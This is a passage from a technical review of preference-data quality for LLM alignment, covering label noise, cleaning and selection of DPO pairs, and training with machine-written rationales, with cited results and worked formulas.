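| *Unbiased Alignment*, HH | Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| *Unbiased Alignment*, TL;DR | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
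| *Unbiased Alignment*, TL;DR | Dr.DPO | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |

With 40% of the HH labels flipped, plain DPO lost 4.9 points in one study and 15.6 in the other. How much noise hurts performance evidently depends heavily on the training set-up, so a team can't rely on a figure from someone else's experiment.

### A second opinion or a new pair?

Asking more people about the same pair lowers the error rate. If each voter is wrong 25% of the time, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is 15.6% ($0.25^3 + 3 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75$), so the majority label is worth $(1 - 0.3125)^2 = 0.47$ clean labels. One vote on each of three different pairs is worth $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$ clean labels. By this measure, labeling new pairs is better at every error rate, as long as a new pair costs nothing beyond its label.

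In *Get Another Label?*, the classic analysis of repeated labelling, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) trained decision trees on 12 ordinary classification datasets whose labels they had corrupted at set rates. In one case, they started from 50 examples whose labels were 80% correct, and labelling new examples worked better than relabelling the existing ones. Relabelling worked better when they started from 100 examples with labels only 60% correct, even though new examples were free. The formula doesn't predict this because it assumes a learner that averages errors out across examples, while a decision tree or a large neural network can fit individual wrong labels.

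Collecting several labels per pair is more worthwhile when the pairs themselves are expensive. If 25% of labels are wrong, three votes per pair are better value than single labels once a prompt with its two answers costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label, or $0.62 at the crowd price. Ordinary chat data will rarely reach that level because language models write answers cheaply, but it can when specialists have to write the prompts or the team has only a small stock of real user questions. Sheng and colleagues tested a case where an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60% correct. Five votes per example beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

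Extra votes helped more when they went to examples where both the existing votes and the trained models were uncertain. Average accuracy was 79.5% with this targeting, compared with 73.7% when the extra votes were spread evenly.

A majority vote also discards information, because it treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous decision. Sheng and colleagues instead kept both labels and weighted them by their votes, which did at least as well as the majority vote when labels were 60% correct and made no difference at 80%. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues argue that DPO also usually treats pairs that divided the annotators like unanimous ones, so the model overfits to inconsistent labels.

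Test data need repeated votes more than training data do. If 25% of test labels are wrong at random, two reward models with true accuracies of 80% and 84% appear to score 65% and 67%. A larger test set makes these estimates more precise but doesn't bring them closer to the true accuracies. Labeling each test item by the majority of three votes raises them to about 71% and 73%.

### Training methods that allow for errors

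A team can also leave the labels alone and change the loss. The simplest version, often called conservative DPO, assumes that a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) gives it as

$$\mathcal{L}^{\epsilon}(x, y_w, y_l) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_l, y_w)$$

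Conservative DPO lowers DPO's push on a pair from $1-p$ to $1-\epsilon-p$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability of the label. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the push stops when $p$ reaches 90%, which prevents overconfidence. But it barely protects against a wrong label. If the model gives that label a 5% chance, the push only falls from 0.95 to 0.85. In the tests in *On Symmetric Losses*, conservative DPO never beat plain DPO by more than 0.1 points.

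The sigmoid loss in the table handles random flips better. It is symmetric, meaning that the loss on a label, $\ell$, and the loss on its reverse add up to a constant, $C$. With flips at rate $e$, the expected loss is

$$(1-e)\,\ell + e\,(C-\ell) = (1-2e)\,\ell + eC$$

The model that minimizes this loss also minimizes the loss on clean labels, so the errors no longer bias the result. The signal is still as weak as before because the factor $1-2e$ remains. In practice, this method scored about 2.5 points higher than DPO when 20 to 40% of labels were flipped.

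Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy fits badly. It sometimes beats DPO by a large margin in the table, but it was already 14.6 points ahead on TL;DR with no added label flips. Either the original labels contain many errors or the method helps for reasons unrelated to noise.

Random flips are also an easier test than real annotation errors, which tend to follow patterns. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. Once the flips reached 20%, Dr.DPO predicted preferences less accurately than plain DPO, probably because the model learns a consistent error easily and Dr.DPO then treats the correct labels as outliers and gives them less weight. Robust methods can also hurt performance when the data are fairly clean. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), the robust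 variants did slightly worse than the baselines at the lower noise level and better at the higher one.

### Dropping or flipping suspect labels

Cleaning first needs a detector, usually a reward model or an LLM judge that disagrees with the label. The team can then drop the suspect pairs or flip their labels. Suppose that 25 of 100 labels are wrong and the detector marks 10 as suspect. The formula gives the value of the cleaned data relative to the original:

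| Suspect labels that are really wrong | After flipping them | After dropping them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.96 | 1.60 |
| 5 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 2.5 of 10 (chance) | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Flipping the labels that a detector flags as wrong helps more than dropping them if the detector is excellent, but does more harm if it is poor. With a detector that is right half the time, flipping gains nothing, while dropping still gains 11%.

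Experiments mostly favour dropping pairs with suspect labels over flipping the labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, a smaller set with human ratings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each cleaned dataset with DPO, and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The best method dropped every pair in which more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher. The average score rose from 6.00 to 7.29 on HH and from 6.32 to 8.48 on SafeRLHF, with small gains on the other two. When they flipped the same labels instead, the score rose to 7.01 on HH but fell on the other three datasets, reaching 3.18 on SafeRLHF.

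They then read 50 of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs. Many had prompts with little content to respond to, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the label can't fix these pairs, because neither answer should be preferred.

Dropping by committee also raised the score in 26 of 28 tests with seven other training algorithms. With four other base models, it raised the score every time on HH and SafeRLHF but lowered it in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Cleaning seems to help mainly where the original labels were poor.

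Yeh and Li also report how often answers from a model trained on cleaned data beat or tied those from a model trained on the uncleaned data. Since ties count as successes, a rate above 50% doesn't show an improvement. One method reached 52.5% on SafeRLHF while its average score fell by almost half.

The committee did better, but its reward models were trained on other preference datasets, so cleaning with them brings in labels that someone else paid for. The reward model that scored the results may also favor the same kinds of responses as the committee. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without a ground truth they can't tell how many of the dropped labels were wrong. They also didn't compare cleaning with buying more labels, so their results don't show how many new labels cleaning could replace.

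Evidence is mixed on whether a dataset can be cleaned using only its own labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), the researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and used it to find and flip suspect ones. DPO's win rate against the SFT model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. Yeh and Li tried a similar method on HH, flipping the labels that reward models trained on the same data scored as least plausible, and their average score fell from 6.00 to 5.25.

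### Relabelling a known fault

Movva and colleagues looked for patterns in the labels rather than individual errors. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair of answers by a few recurring differences between them, and had a language model put each difference into words. They then used a regression to estimate how each difference affects people's choices.

In votes from the public chatbot arena, refusing a request had the largest effect on an answer's chance of winning, lowering it by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and the winning answer often contained unsafe content. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, far below chance (25%). After researchers flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs that showed the pattern most strongly, the safety score rose to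 46.2%, and accuracy on the other parts of the test stayed within the margin of error.

This is one of the clearest cases where work on the data achieved something that more labels wouldn't have, since another 100,000 votes from the same site would presumably have repeated the pattern. But most of these labels were probably not noise, because the voters may well have preferred what they chose. The researchers overruled this preference because they decided a model should not learn it.

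The same tool shows why someone should read the pairs before flipping any labels. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasize sustainability are 34 points less likely to win. In the examples that Movva and colleagues read, sustainability had little to do with the question. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

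### What happens to minority preferences

Cleaning can also remove labels that are correct but unusual. Suppose that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, everyone else prefers lists, and all of them vote on format alone. With one vote per pair, paragraphs win 18% of the time. With the majority of three votes, they win 8.6% of the time. A committee of reward models that all learned to score lists higher would mark nearly every vote for paragraphs as an error.

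The best reply is that ordinary training doesn't serve this minority either. A standard reward model fits one reward to everybody, so it scores lists higher whether paragraphs win 18% or 8.6% of the time. Helping the minority requires knowing who gave which label. Movva and colleagues used the annotator identities in Community Alignment to estimate each person's taste in format. With 16 conversations per person, this improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1% on a standard measure. Deleting the unusual votes would have made that impossible, so the reply justifies cleaning only if the team also keeps the original labels.

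Yeh and colleagues tried to clean labels according to the cause of the problem, leaving differences of taste alone. They flipped labels that conflicted with the rankings of all eight reward models, dropped harmlessness pairs with low agreement because both answers were often bad, and kept everything else. On 100 prompts, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original HH. However, when they examined labels from the flipped group, they attributed 18% of the cases to subjective prompts or to different criteria and thresholds, so the method overruled some people who had made no mistake.

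They advise teams collecting new data to give annotators a "both are bad" option and to ask them to recheck a label when every reward model's ranking contradicts it. The annotator can then correct a mistake or keep an unusual choice. The choice of annotators still determines whose preferences the dataset represents.

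## Can a selected part of a preference dataset match the whole?

A team that drops suspect pairs is already training on part of its dataset. Data selection also leaves out correctly labeled pairs that seem to improve the model little or make it worse. Several studies report that training on half of a dataset, or even a tenth, produces a better policy than training on all of it.

Selecting a subset saves very little money for a team that has already paid $25,000 for labels on 50,000 pairs, because fine-tuning on 40,000 fewer pairs would cost about $8 less. The saving in time is larger. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025), scoring all 77,000 machine-labelled pairs in the Skywork dataset, selecting a tenth and training on that tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full set.

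Unless the team can apply the rule before labelling, the main reason to select is therefore that the subset may produce a better model.

### How the scoring rules work

The simplest rule scores both answers with a public reward model and subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. The result is the external margin. A large positive margin means the chosen answer scored much higher, which matches the label. A margin near zero means the answers scored about the same, and a negative margin means the rejected answer scored higher, which contradicts the label.

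The second rule uses the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards under DPO, called the implicit margin:

$$m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

For example, if DPO training has made the chosen answer 20 times as likely and the rejected answer twice as likely, the odds favoring the chosen answer have grown by a factor of 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit margin is $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$.

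These two margins often disagree. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found only a weak correlation between them on UltraFeedback, and some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. They therefore combine the two. First they train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, so that it can supply implicit margins. An 8-billion-parameter public reward model supplies the external ones. They cut off extreme values, rescale each margin to a number between 0 and 1, and treat it as the probability that the label is right. The combined probability is

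$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

The formula assumes that the two sources' errors are independent. A low score from either source reduces the combined probability. For example, two scores of 0.7 combine to 0.84, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69. The pairs with the highest combined probability form the training set.

Deng and colleagues prefer large margins because, they argue, label errors shrink the reward differences that a model learns. Pairs with a clear winner are less likely to be mislabeled, and they push the differences back up. But if every pair has a clear winner, the model can keep reducing its loss by enlarging the differences without limit, so training also needs regularization or early stopping.

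Influence functions measure more directly whether training on one pair helps with others. Ideally, one would train the model with and without the pair and compare the loss on a validation set, but that would take a separate training run for every pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a common approximation:

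$$\mathrm{IF}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;d)$$

Here $\ell(\theta;d)$ is the DPO loss on pair $d$, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}})$ is the average loss on the validation set. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how a small change in the weights would affect the loss. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on the pair also lowers it on the validation set, and the influence is positive.

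Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on each third separately. Only the middle third steadily lowered the loss on test pairs. The low-influence third raised it. The high-influence third lowered it at first and then raised it, apparently because the model overfitted to a narrow group of pairs. The truncated influence function therefore keeps the middle pairs and drops those with the highest and lowest influence.

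Calculating influence for those 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours on an H100 GPU with the Llama model. A faster method took five minutes. It scores each pair by its implicit margin and by how much lower its loss is under a second model trained on the validation set. It then keeps the pairs in the middle range on both scores.

### Are hard pairs useful or harmful?

A pair is hard for a model if its margin is small or negative, meaning that the model can't tell which answer people prefer or gets it wrong. The selection studies reach different conclusions about whether to keep such pairs. The table shows their results on UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues measured win rates against the SFT model, while the other win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

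| Study | Pairs kept, by implicit margin | Share kept | Model | Length-controlled win rate, subset vs whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Highest, if the external margin is also high | 10% | Llama-3-8B | 19.5% vs 17.3% |
| Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | Highest | 50% | Llama-3-8B | 24.9% vs 18.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Middle, if the loss difference is also in the middle | 64% | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.1% vs 78.4% |
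| Qi and colleagues | Lowest | 10% | Tulu 3 8B | 18.4% vs 18.4% |

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs harm training. They split the dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half and measured its loss on the pairs in the other half. After three rounds, they averaged each pair's losses and kept the easiest half of the pairs, those with the lowest averages. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a win rate of 15.1% when trained on the whole dataset and 27.1% when trained on the easy pairs, a larger gain than the Llama model's in the table. The win rates for the whole dataset come from an earlier paper, so some of the gain may reflect a different training recipe. But the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with four models and two datasets. They tuned the learning rate for the whole dataset and reused it for the easy subset, which still worked better every time.

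DPO's loss falls as the implicit margin rises, so pairs with a low loss have a large margin. Gao et al. and Deng et al. therefore recommend much the same pairs, though they describe them differently.

It is less clear why the hard pairs do harm. Gao and colleagues think these pairs exceed the model's capacity. In their tests with Qwen2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the decline. But that test only rules out the possibility that nearly all of these labels were wrong. If 40% of the flipped labels had been wrong to begin with, 60% would be wrong after flipping.

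Qi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They took a Llama 3 model that had already been trained with DPO elsewhere, ranked the pairs in four datasets by its implicit margins and kept the 10% with the lowest margins. They report that reward models trained on these subsets beat those trained on the full datasets in over 67.5% of cases. But in their published results, the subset wins only 11 of 20 comparisons and only one of the four overall scores. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% with the full set to 61.4% with the subset. The subset did better when used for DPO, winning seven of eight comparisons by 0.1 to 2.7 points.

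The theoretical argument is that DPO gives more weight to a pair with a margin near zero than to one the model already gets right. This is true for the model that calculated the margins. But a new policy starts with all its own margins at zero, so its first training step gives every pair the same weight.

They also rank by the signed margin, so negative values come first. If their selector disagrees with at least a tenth of the labels, every pair they keep has a negative margin. Deng and colleagues found such pairs the most damaging. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on different sets of 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Its win rate was 89.8% with the highest implicit margins, 77.1% with margins near zero and 37.0% with the most negative margins, compared with 82.9% for a random set.

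The conflict most likely comes from the choice of selector. Deng and colleagues used a selector trained on pairs from the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin meant that a label contradicted the pattern in the other labels. Qi and colleagues used a selector trained on other data, so its negative margins may mark preferences that it lacked and that a new model could usefully learn. Checking this would require running both selectors on the same dataset and training the same model on each selection.

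The selector may also explain why Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the very highest margins while Zhang and colleagues drop them. Zhang and colleagues calculated margins with a model that had already trained for an epoch on the same pairs, so its highest margins may belong to pairs it has memorized. A model that has not seen a pair can give it a high margin only if the label fits what the model learned from other pairs.

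There is fairly good evidence for dropping pairs with strongly negative margins, provided that the selector was trained on the same dataset. How many of the remaining pairs to keep depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another, and they found that the selected pairs differed between models, with more overlap within a model family. But Gao and colleagues found that four models learned 300 test pairs in a similar order. These findings are compatible if the ranking of pairs is mostly the same across models but the best cut-off differs.

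### What makes a pair useful?

A large margin can come from a very good chosen answer or a very bad rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model on different pairs of chosen and rejected answers. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected answer was always the worst, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, replacing the worst rejected answer with the second-best lowered the win rate only to 33.6%.

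Another test changed only the rejected answers. Widening the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8 points. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

They also derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

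$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so the policy learns to write like the chosen answers. In practice, $\beta$ is smaller, but the experimental results are consistent with this. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best answers alone reached a win rate of 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for DPO with the same chosen answers and new rejected ones from the current policy.

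If this is right, selection by margin may work partly because it picks pairs with good chosen answers. The main comparison by Deng and colleagues doesn't test this, because none of its baselines ranks pairs by the chosen answer's score alone. The quality of the answers would also limit how much further labels can help, since labeling a pair doesn't improve either answer. A team whose pairs mostly contain mediocre answers may gain more from generating better answers than from having people compare more mediocre ones.

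The rejected answer still matters when it is very close to the chosen one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were going to train and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they kept seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These form 21 possible pairs, so they trained each of four models on 21 datasets, one for each pair.

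Training usually worked best when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. When the rejected answer was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%. Pairing the best and worst answers produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, so the researchers suspect overfitting.

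This effect of the rejected answer is much larger than the one Pan and colleagues found. They used answers from several models, so even the best and second-best probably differed visibly, whereas Xiao and colleagues compared answers from a single model. DPO seems to need a clear difference between the two answers, beyond which making the rejected answer worse helps little. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, also favours moderate margins and high-scoring answers. It reports an average gain of 5.3 points with 14,000 pairs, but it also changed the prompts and the annotation method, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of that gain.

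Sampling more answers to find better ones also has limits. Xiao and colleagues used their finding to design a method that pairs the worst of five answers, as the rejected answer, with the best of a larger sample, as the chosen one. With 400 answers per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1%, but an earlier team had reached 48.2% with the same base model and five answers per prompt.

### What do random subsets achieve?

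When a selected subset beats the whole dataset, the selection rule may be good, or the whole dataset may be a weak baseline. Comparing the selected subset with random subsets of the same size helps to distinguish these explanations. The table gives results in per cent, which are comparable only within a row.

| Study, data and test | Share kept | Random subset | Selected subset | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
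| Deng and colleagues, TL;DR, win rate | 2,000 pairs | 46.5 | 83.3 | 36.8 |
| Deng and colleagues, HH, win rate | 2,000 pairs | 84.3 | 90.3 | 92.0 |
| Deng and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10% | 12.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B, against SFT model | 64% | 75.9 | 87.1 | 78.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Qwen3-8B, against SFT model | 64% | 64.1 | 71.5 | 63.9 |
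| Qi and colleagues, Skywork, AlpacaEval 2 | 10% | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| Qi and colleagues, SHP, AlpacaEval 2 | 10% | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Qi and colleagues, HH, reward-model accuracy | 10% | 68.0 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

The selected subset beats the random one in every row, so the rules pick out something useful. On Skywork and SHP, the difference is only about one point, less than the sampling error of a single win rate near 18% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

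In three rows, even the random subset beats the whole dataset. The gap is largest on TL;DR, where a model trained on 2,000 random summary comparisons scored almost 10 points higher than one trained on the full set. More pairs from the same source shouldn't make a policy worse unless something is wrong with the training. Deng and colleagues trained every model for two epochs at the same learning rate, so a model trained on the full set took 20 to 50 times as many steps as one trained on 2,000 pairs. The models trained on the full sets may have overfitted. If so, stopping training earlier could recover some of the loss without any selection rule.

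Overfitting alone doesn't explain why the selected subset did better than the full dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, a random 64% of UltraFeedback did slightly worse than the whole, while the selected 64% did much better. Training on the pairs that the selection rule dropped gave a win rate of only 61.2%. The subset also did better in the learning-rate test by Gao and colleagues, even though the test's setup favoured the full dataset.

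But a subset can easily beat the full dataset on UltraFeedback, because its rejected answers were picked at random, which left some pairs with hardly any difference in quality. Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs did less damage in a smaller, more carefully prepared dataset. Gains on UltraFeedback may therefore come largely from correcting faults in how it was built, and a team with better data should expect smaller gains.

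The results with human labels are more modest. In the three rows for SHP and HH, which both contain human preferences, the selected subset roughly matches the full dataset. TL;DR also has human labels, but its full dataset is a poor benchmark because it performs worse than a random fraction of the same data.

The reward-model result on HH gives a rough estimate of how much data selection saves. Training on the whole dataset instead of a random tenth, an increase of 3.3 doublings, raised accuracy by 3.1 points, or 0.93 points per doubling. Selecting the tenth instead of drawing it at random raised accuracy by 2.5 points, which is equivalent to having $2^{2.54/0.93}$, or about 6.6, times as much data. The selected tenth was therefore equivalent to about two thirds of the dataset. An error of one point in the accuracy would roughly halve or double this factor. The reward model trained on only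 a tenth of the pairs, but people had labelled all of them.

### Can a team select pairs before labelling them?

All these rules use the label, because the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Without a label, a model can estimate how far apart two answers' scores are, but not whether people would agree about which answer is better.

Having people label only the pairs with a large margin in either direction would add little information, because those are the pairs where their choices are easiest to predict. The team could almost as well use the reward model's own labels. People would be needed mainly to reveal where they disagree with the model, and the margin rules discard those cases. Keeping them doesn't help either, since Deng and colleagues found that a policy learns from pairs with strongly negative margins just as quickly as from pairs with strongly positive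 ones, but becomes worse.

Findings about the answers themselves are easier to use before labelling. A team can generate several answers to each prompt, have a reward model pick a strong one and a clearly weaker one, and ask people to label only that pair. This should improve the chosen answers, but it has the same drawback, because the reward model has already predicted the label. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, the reward model made the final choice without human labels.

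The opposite approach, often used in active learning, is to ask people to label pairs that a model scores almost equally. Each label then provides close to one bit of information, but annotators also disagree most on these pairs.

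## Can machine-written explanations of preferences replace additional labels?

When two responses are close in quality, the label could easily have gone the other way, and it doesn't include the reason for the choice. A team can add reasons to the pairs it already has instead of looking for better pairs. People write explanations slowly, but a language model can produce one for about a cent or less.

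Just and colleagues reported a threefold saving from machine-written explanations when they trained a policy on pairs with rationales. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) reported a 40-fold saving from giving critiques to a reward model. These figures can't be compared directly because the methods are very different.

### Training a policy to explain the label

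Just and colleagues start with pairs that already have labels. A language model reads the prompt, both answers and the label, and writes a rationale. For the question about the South African president, it might write that GPT-4's answer names the current president, while "Jacob Zuma" is out of date. The rationale identifies accuracy as the relevant difference between the answers, which the label alone can't do.

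Let $\rho$ stand for the rationale. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of seeing both the label and the rationale is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l,\ \rho \mid x) = P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; P(\rho \mid x,\ y_w \succ y_l)$$

The first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability that DPO already uses. For the second, Just and colleagues use the policy itself. They show it the prompt and both answers, ask why the chosen one is better, and calculate how likely it is to write $\rho$. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the loss for rationale-enriched DPO:

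$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big) + \gamma \log \pi_\theta(\rho \mid x,\ y_w \succ y_l)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. The second trains the policy to predict the rationale token by token, as in supervised fine-tuning. The chain rule implies a weight $\gamma$ of 1, but the main experiments set it to 2. The trained policy answers users without writing a rationale first, so the method adds no compute when the model is used.

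The second term can have a large effect on training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO term initially pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer with a strength of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The rationale term does the same for the rationale with a strength of 2, or about 0.03 if the code averages over the tokens of a 60-token rationale. So the policy learns roughly as much from the explanation as from the label, and possibly far more.

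The quality of the explanation therefore matters, and the published examples are not reassuring. In one pair, the question is about organs that secrete hormones, and the chosen answer names the kidneys. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote two rationales for it. According to the shorter one, the rejected answer is too detailed. According to the longer one, the chosen answer is better for its detail and the rejected one doesn't name any hormones, so at least one of the rationales must misdescribe the pair.

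The model was told which answer had won and produced a reason both times. It would presumably also produce a reason for a wrong label, and the rationale would then reinforce the error. A team that adds such rationales should clean its labels first.

### Three thousand pairs instead of nine thousand

Just and colleagues took 12,000 training pairs from Orca and another 12,000 from UltraFeedback, both of which have AI labels. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the rationales and was also the main model they trained. For each dataset, GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers on 512 test prompts.

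On Orca, plain DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against the SFT model after 9,000 pairs. With rationales, the policy reached that level after 3,000 pairs, a saving factor of 3, and later rose above 66%. On UltraFeedback, plain DPO got worse with more data. On both datasets, the policy trained with rationales also won more than 60% of direct comparisons against a plain DPO model trained on 11,000 or 12,000 pairs. It was already ahead after training on 1,000 pairs.

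The factor of 3 is a rough estimate. A win rate of 60% on 512 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the DPO curve is almost flat near 9,000 pairs, so the two methods could have matched at quite a different number of pairs. A saving factor can't be calculated for the 66% win rate because plain DPO never reached it.

| Trained on | Measure | Plain DPO | DPO with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
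| Orca | Average answer length | 2,021 | 364 |
| Orca | Correct answers on TriviaQA | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Average answer length | 2,066 | 1,299 |
| UltraFeedback | Correct answers on TriviaQA | 31.5% | 33.1% |

The researchers used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to check whether the models make things up. The differences of 0.8 and 1.6 points are small. An answer also has to match the reference text exactly, so a model that answers more directly may score better without getting more facts right.

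The gain from rationales depended on the model. Just and colleagues tried six values of $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 on Orca. The base version of Mistral-7B won 60 to 66% of comparisons against plain DPO, and the Instruct version won 55 to 62%. Zephyr-7B, which had already been trained with DPO, won 55 to 58% with short, general rationales and only 48 to 51% with detailed ones.

The main model also learned faster from general rationales. These tend to repeat the same few standards, such as clarity, conciseness and directness, which carry over from one pair to the next. This fits the paper's theoretical analysis, which predicts the largest savings when a rationale helps to predict the label and contains little other information.

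Both datasets have AI labels, so the 6,000 labels the experiment saved would have cost very little. A rationale costs as much as another AI label, which makes the break-even factor 2, so an estimated factor of 3 leaves little room for error. With human labels, a factor of 3 would easily cover the cost of the rationales. But the factor may be lower for human labels, because a language model can probably guess another model's reasons more easily than a person's. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback by general standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness, the same standards a model would mention if asked to explain a preference.

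### Why do the rationales help?

The simplest explanation is that the rationales make answers shorter. On Orca, the policy trained with rationales wrote less than a fifth as much as the one trained with plain DPO. Just and colleagues asked GPT-4o which answer was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", so they were instructing it to reward brevity. In all three general rationales printed in the paper, one criticism of the rejected answer is that it contains too much.

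Plain DPO was also a weak baseline in this respect. The chosen answers in Orca average 784 characters and the rejected ones 978, yet the DPO model's answers averaged about 2,000. Its training had gone wrong in a way that better settings or a length penalty might have fixed. Just and colleagues cite a version of DPO with such a penalty but do not include it in the comparison.

Length can't explain the whole benefit of rationales, though. The paper also tests Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, including its length-controlled version. The original models, the DPO models and the models trained with rationales all averaged between 1,627 and 1,899 characters per answer there, and rationales still raised win rates above those of plain DPO. However, it is hard to say how much of the gain on Orca is due to brevity.

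Two control experiments show that the content of the rationales matters. This counts against another possible explanation, regularization, in which any extra text helps by keeping the policy from fitting the labels too closely. When Just and colleagues shuffled the detailed rationales so that each one belonged to a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original rationales. When they reversed the meaning of the general rationales, the model won 10% and lost 87%.

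But these results are too lopsided to settle the question. The model trained on shuffled rationales wins less than 1% of comparisons with the enriched version, while plain DPO wins roughly 40%, so the shuffled text did serious damage rather than merely failing to help. The reversed rationales also did harm even though every label was unchanged, which confirms that the explanation can outweigh the label. The experiment did not include text that is relevant and harmless but gives no reason for the preference, such as a summary of the chosen answer.

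A test with a different algorithm, ORPO, gives weak evidence that rationales do more than regularize training. ORPO combines a preference loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers, so it already includes some regularization. Even so, the model trained with rationales beat the one trained without them by 55% to 43%.

The third suspicion, that the rationales pass on knowledge from a stronger model, is unlikely to be true of rationale-enriched DPO. In the main experiment, the policy learned from rationales that the same model had written. Just and colleagues also tested rationales from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Phi-3-Mini. All three sources gave consistent gains, and results were slightly better when a model learned from its own rationales.

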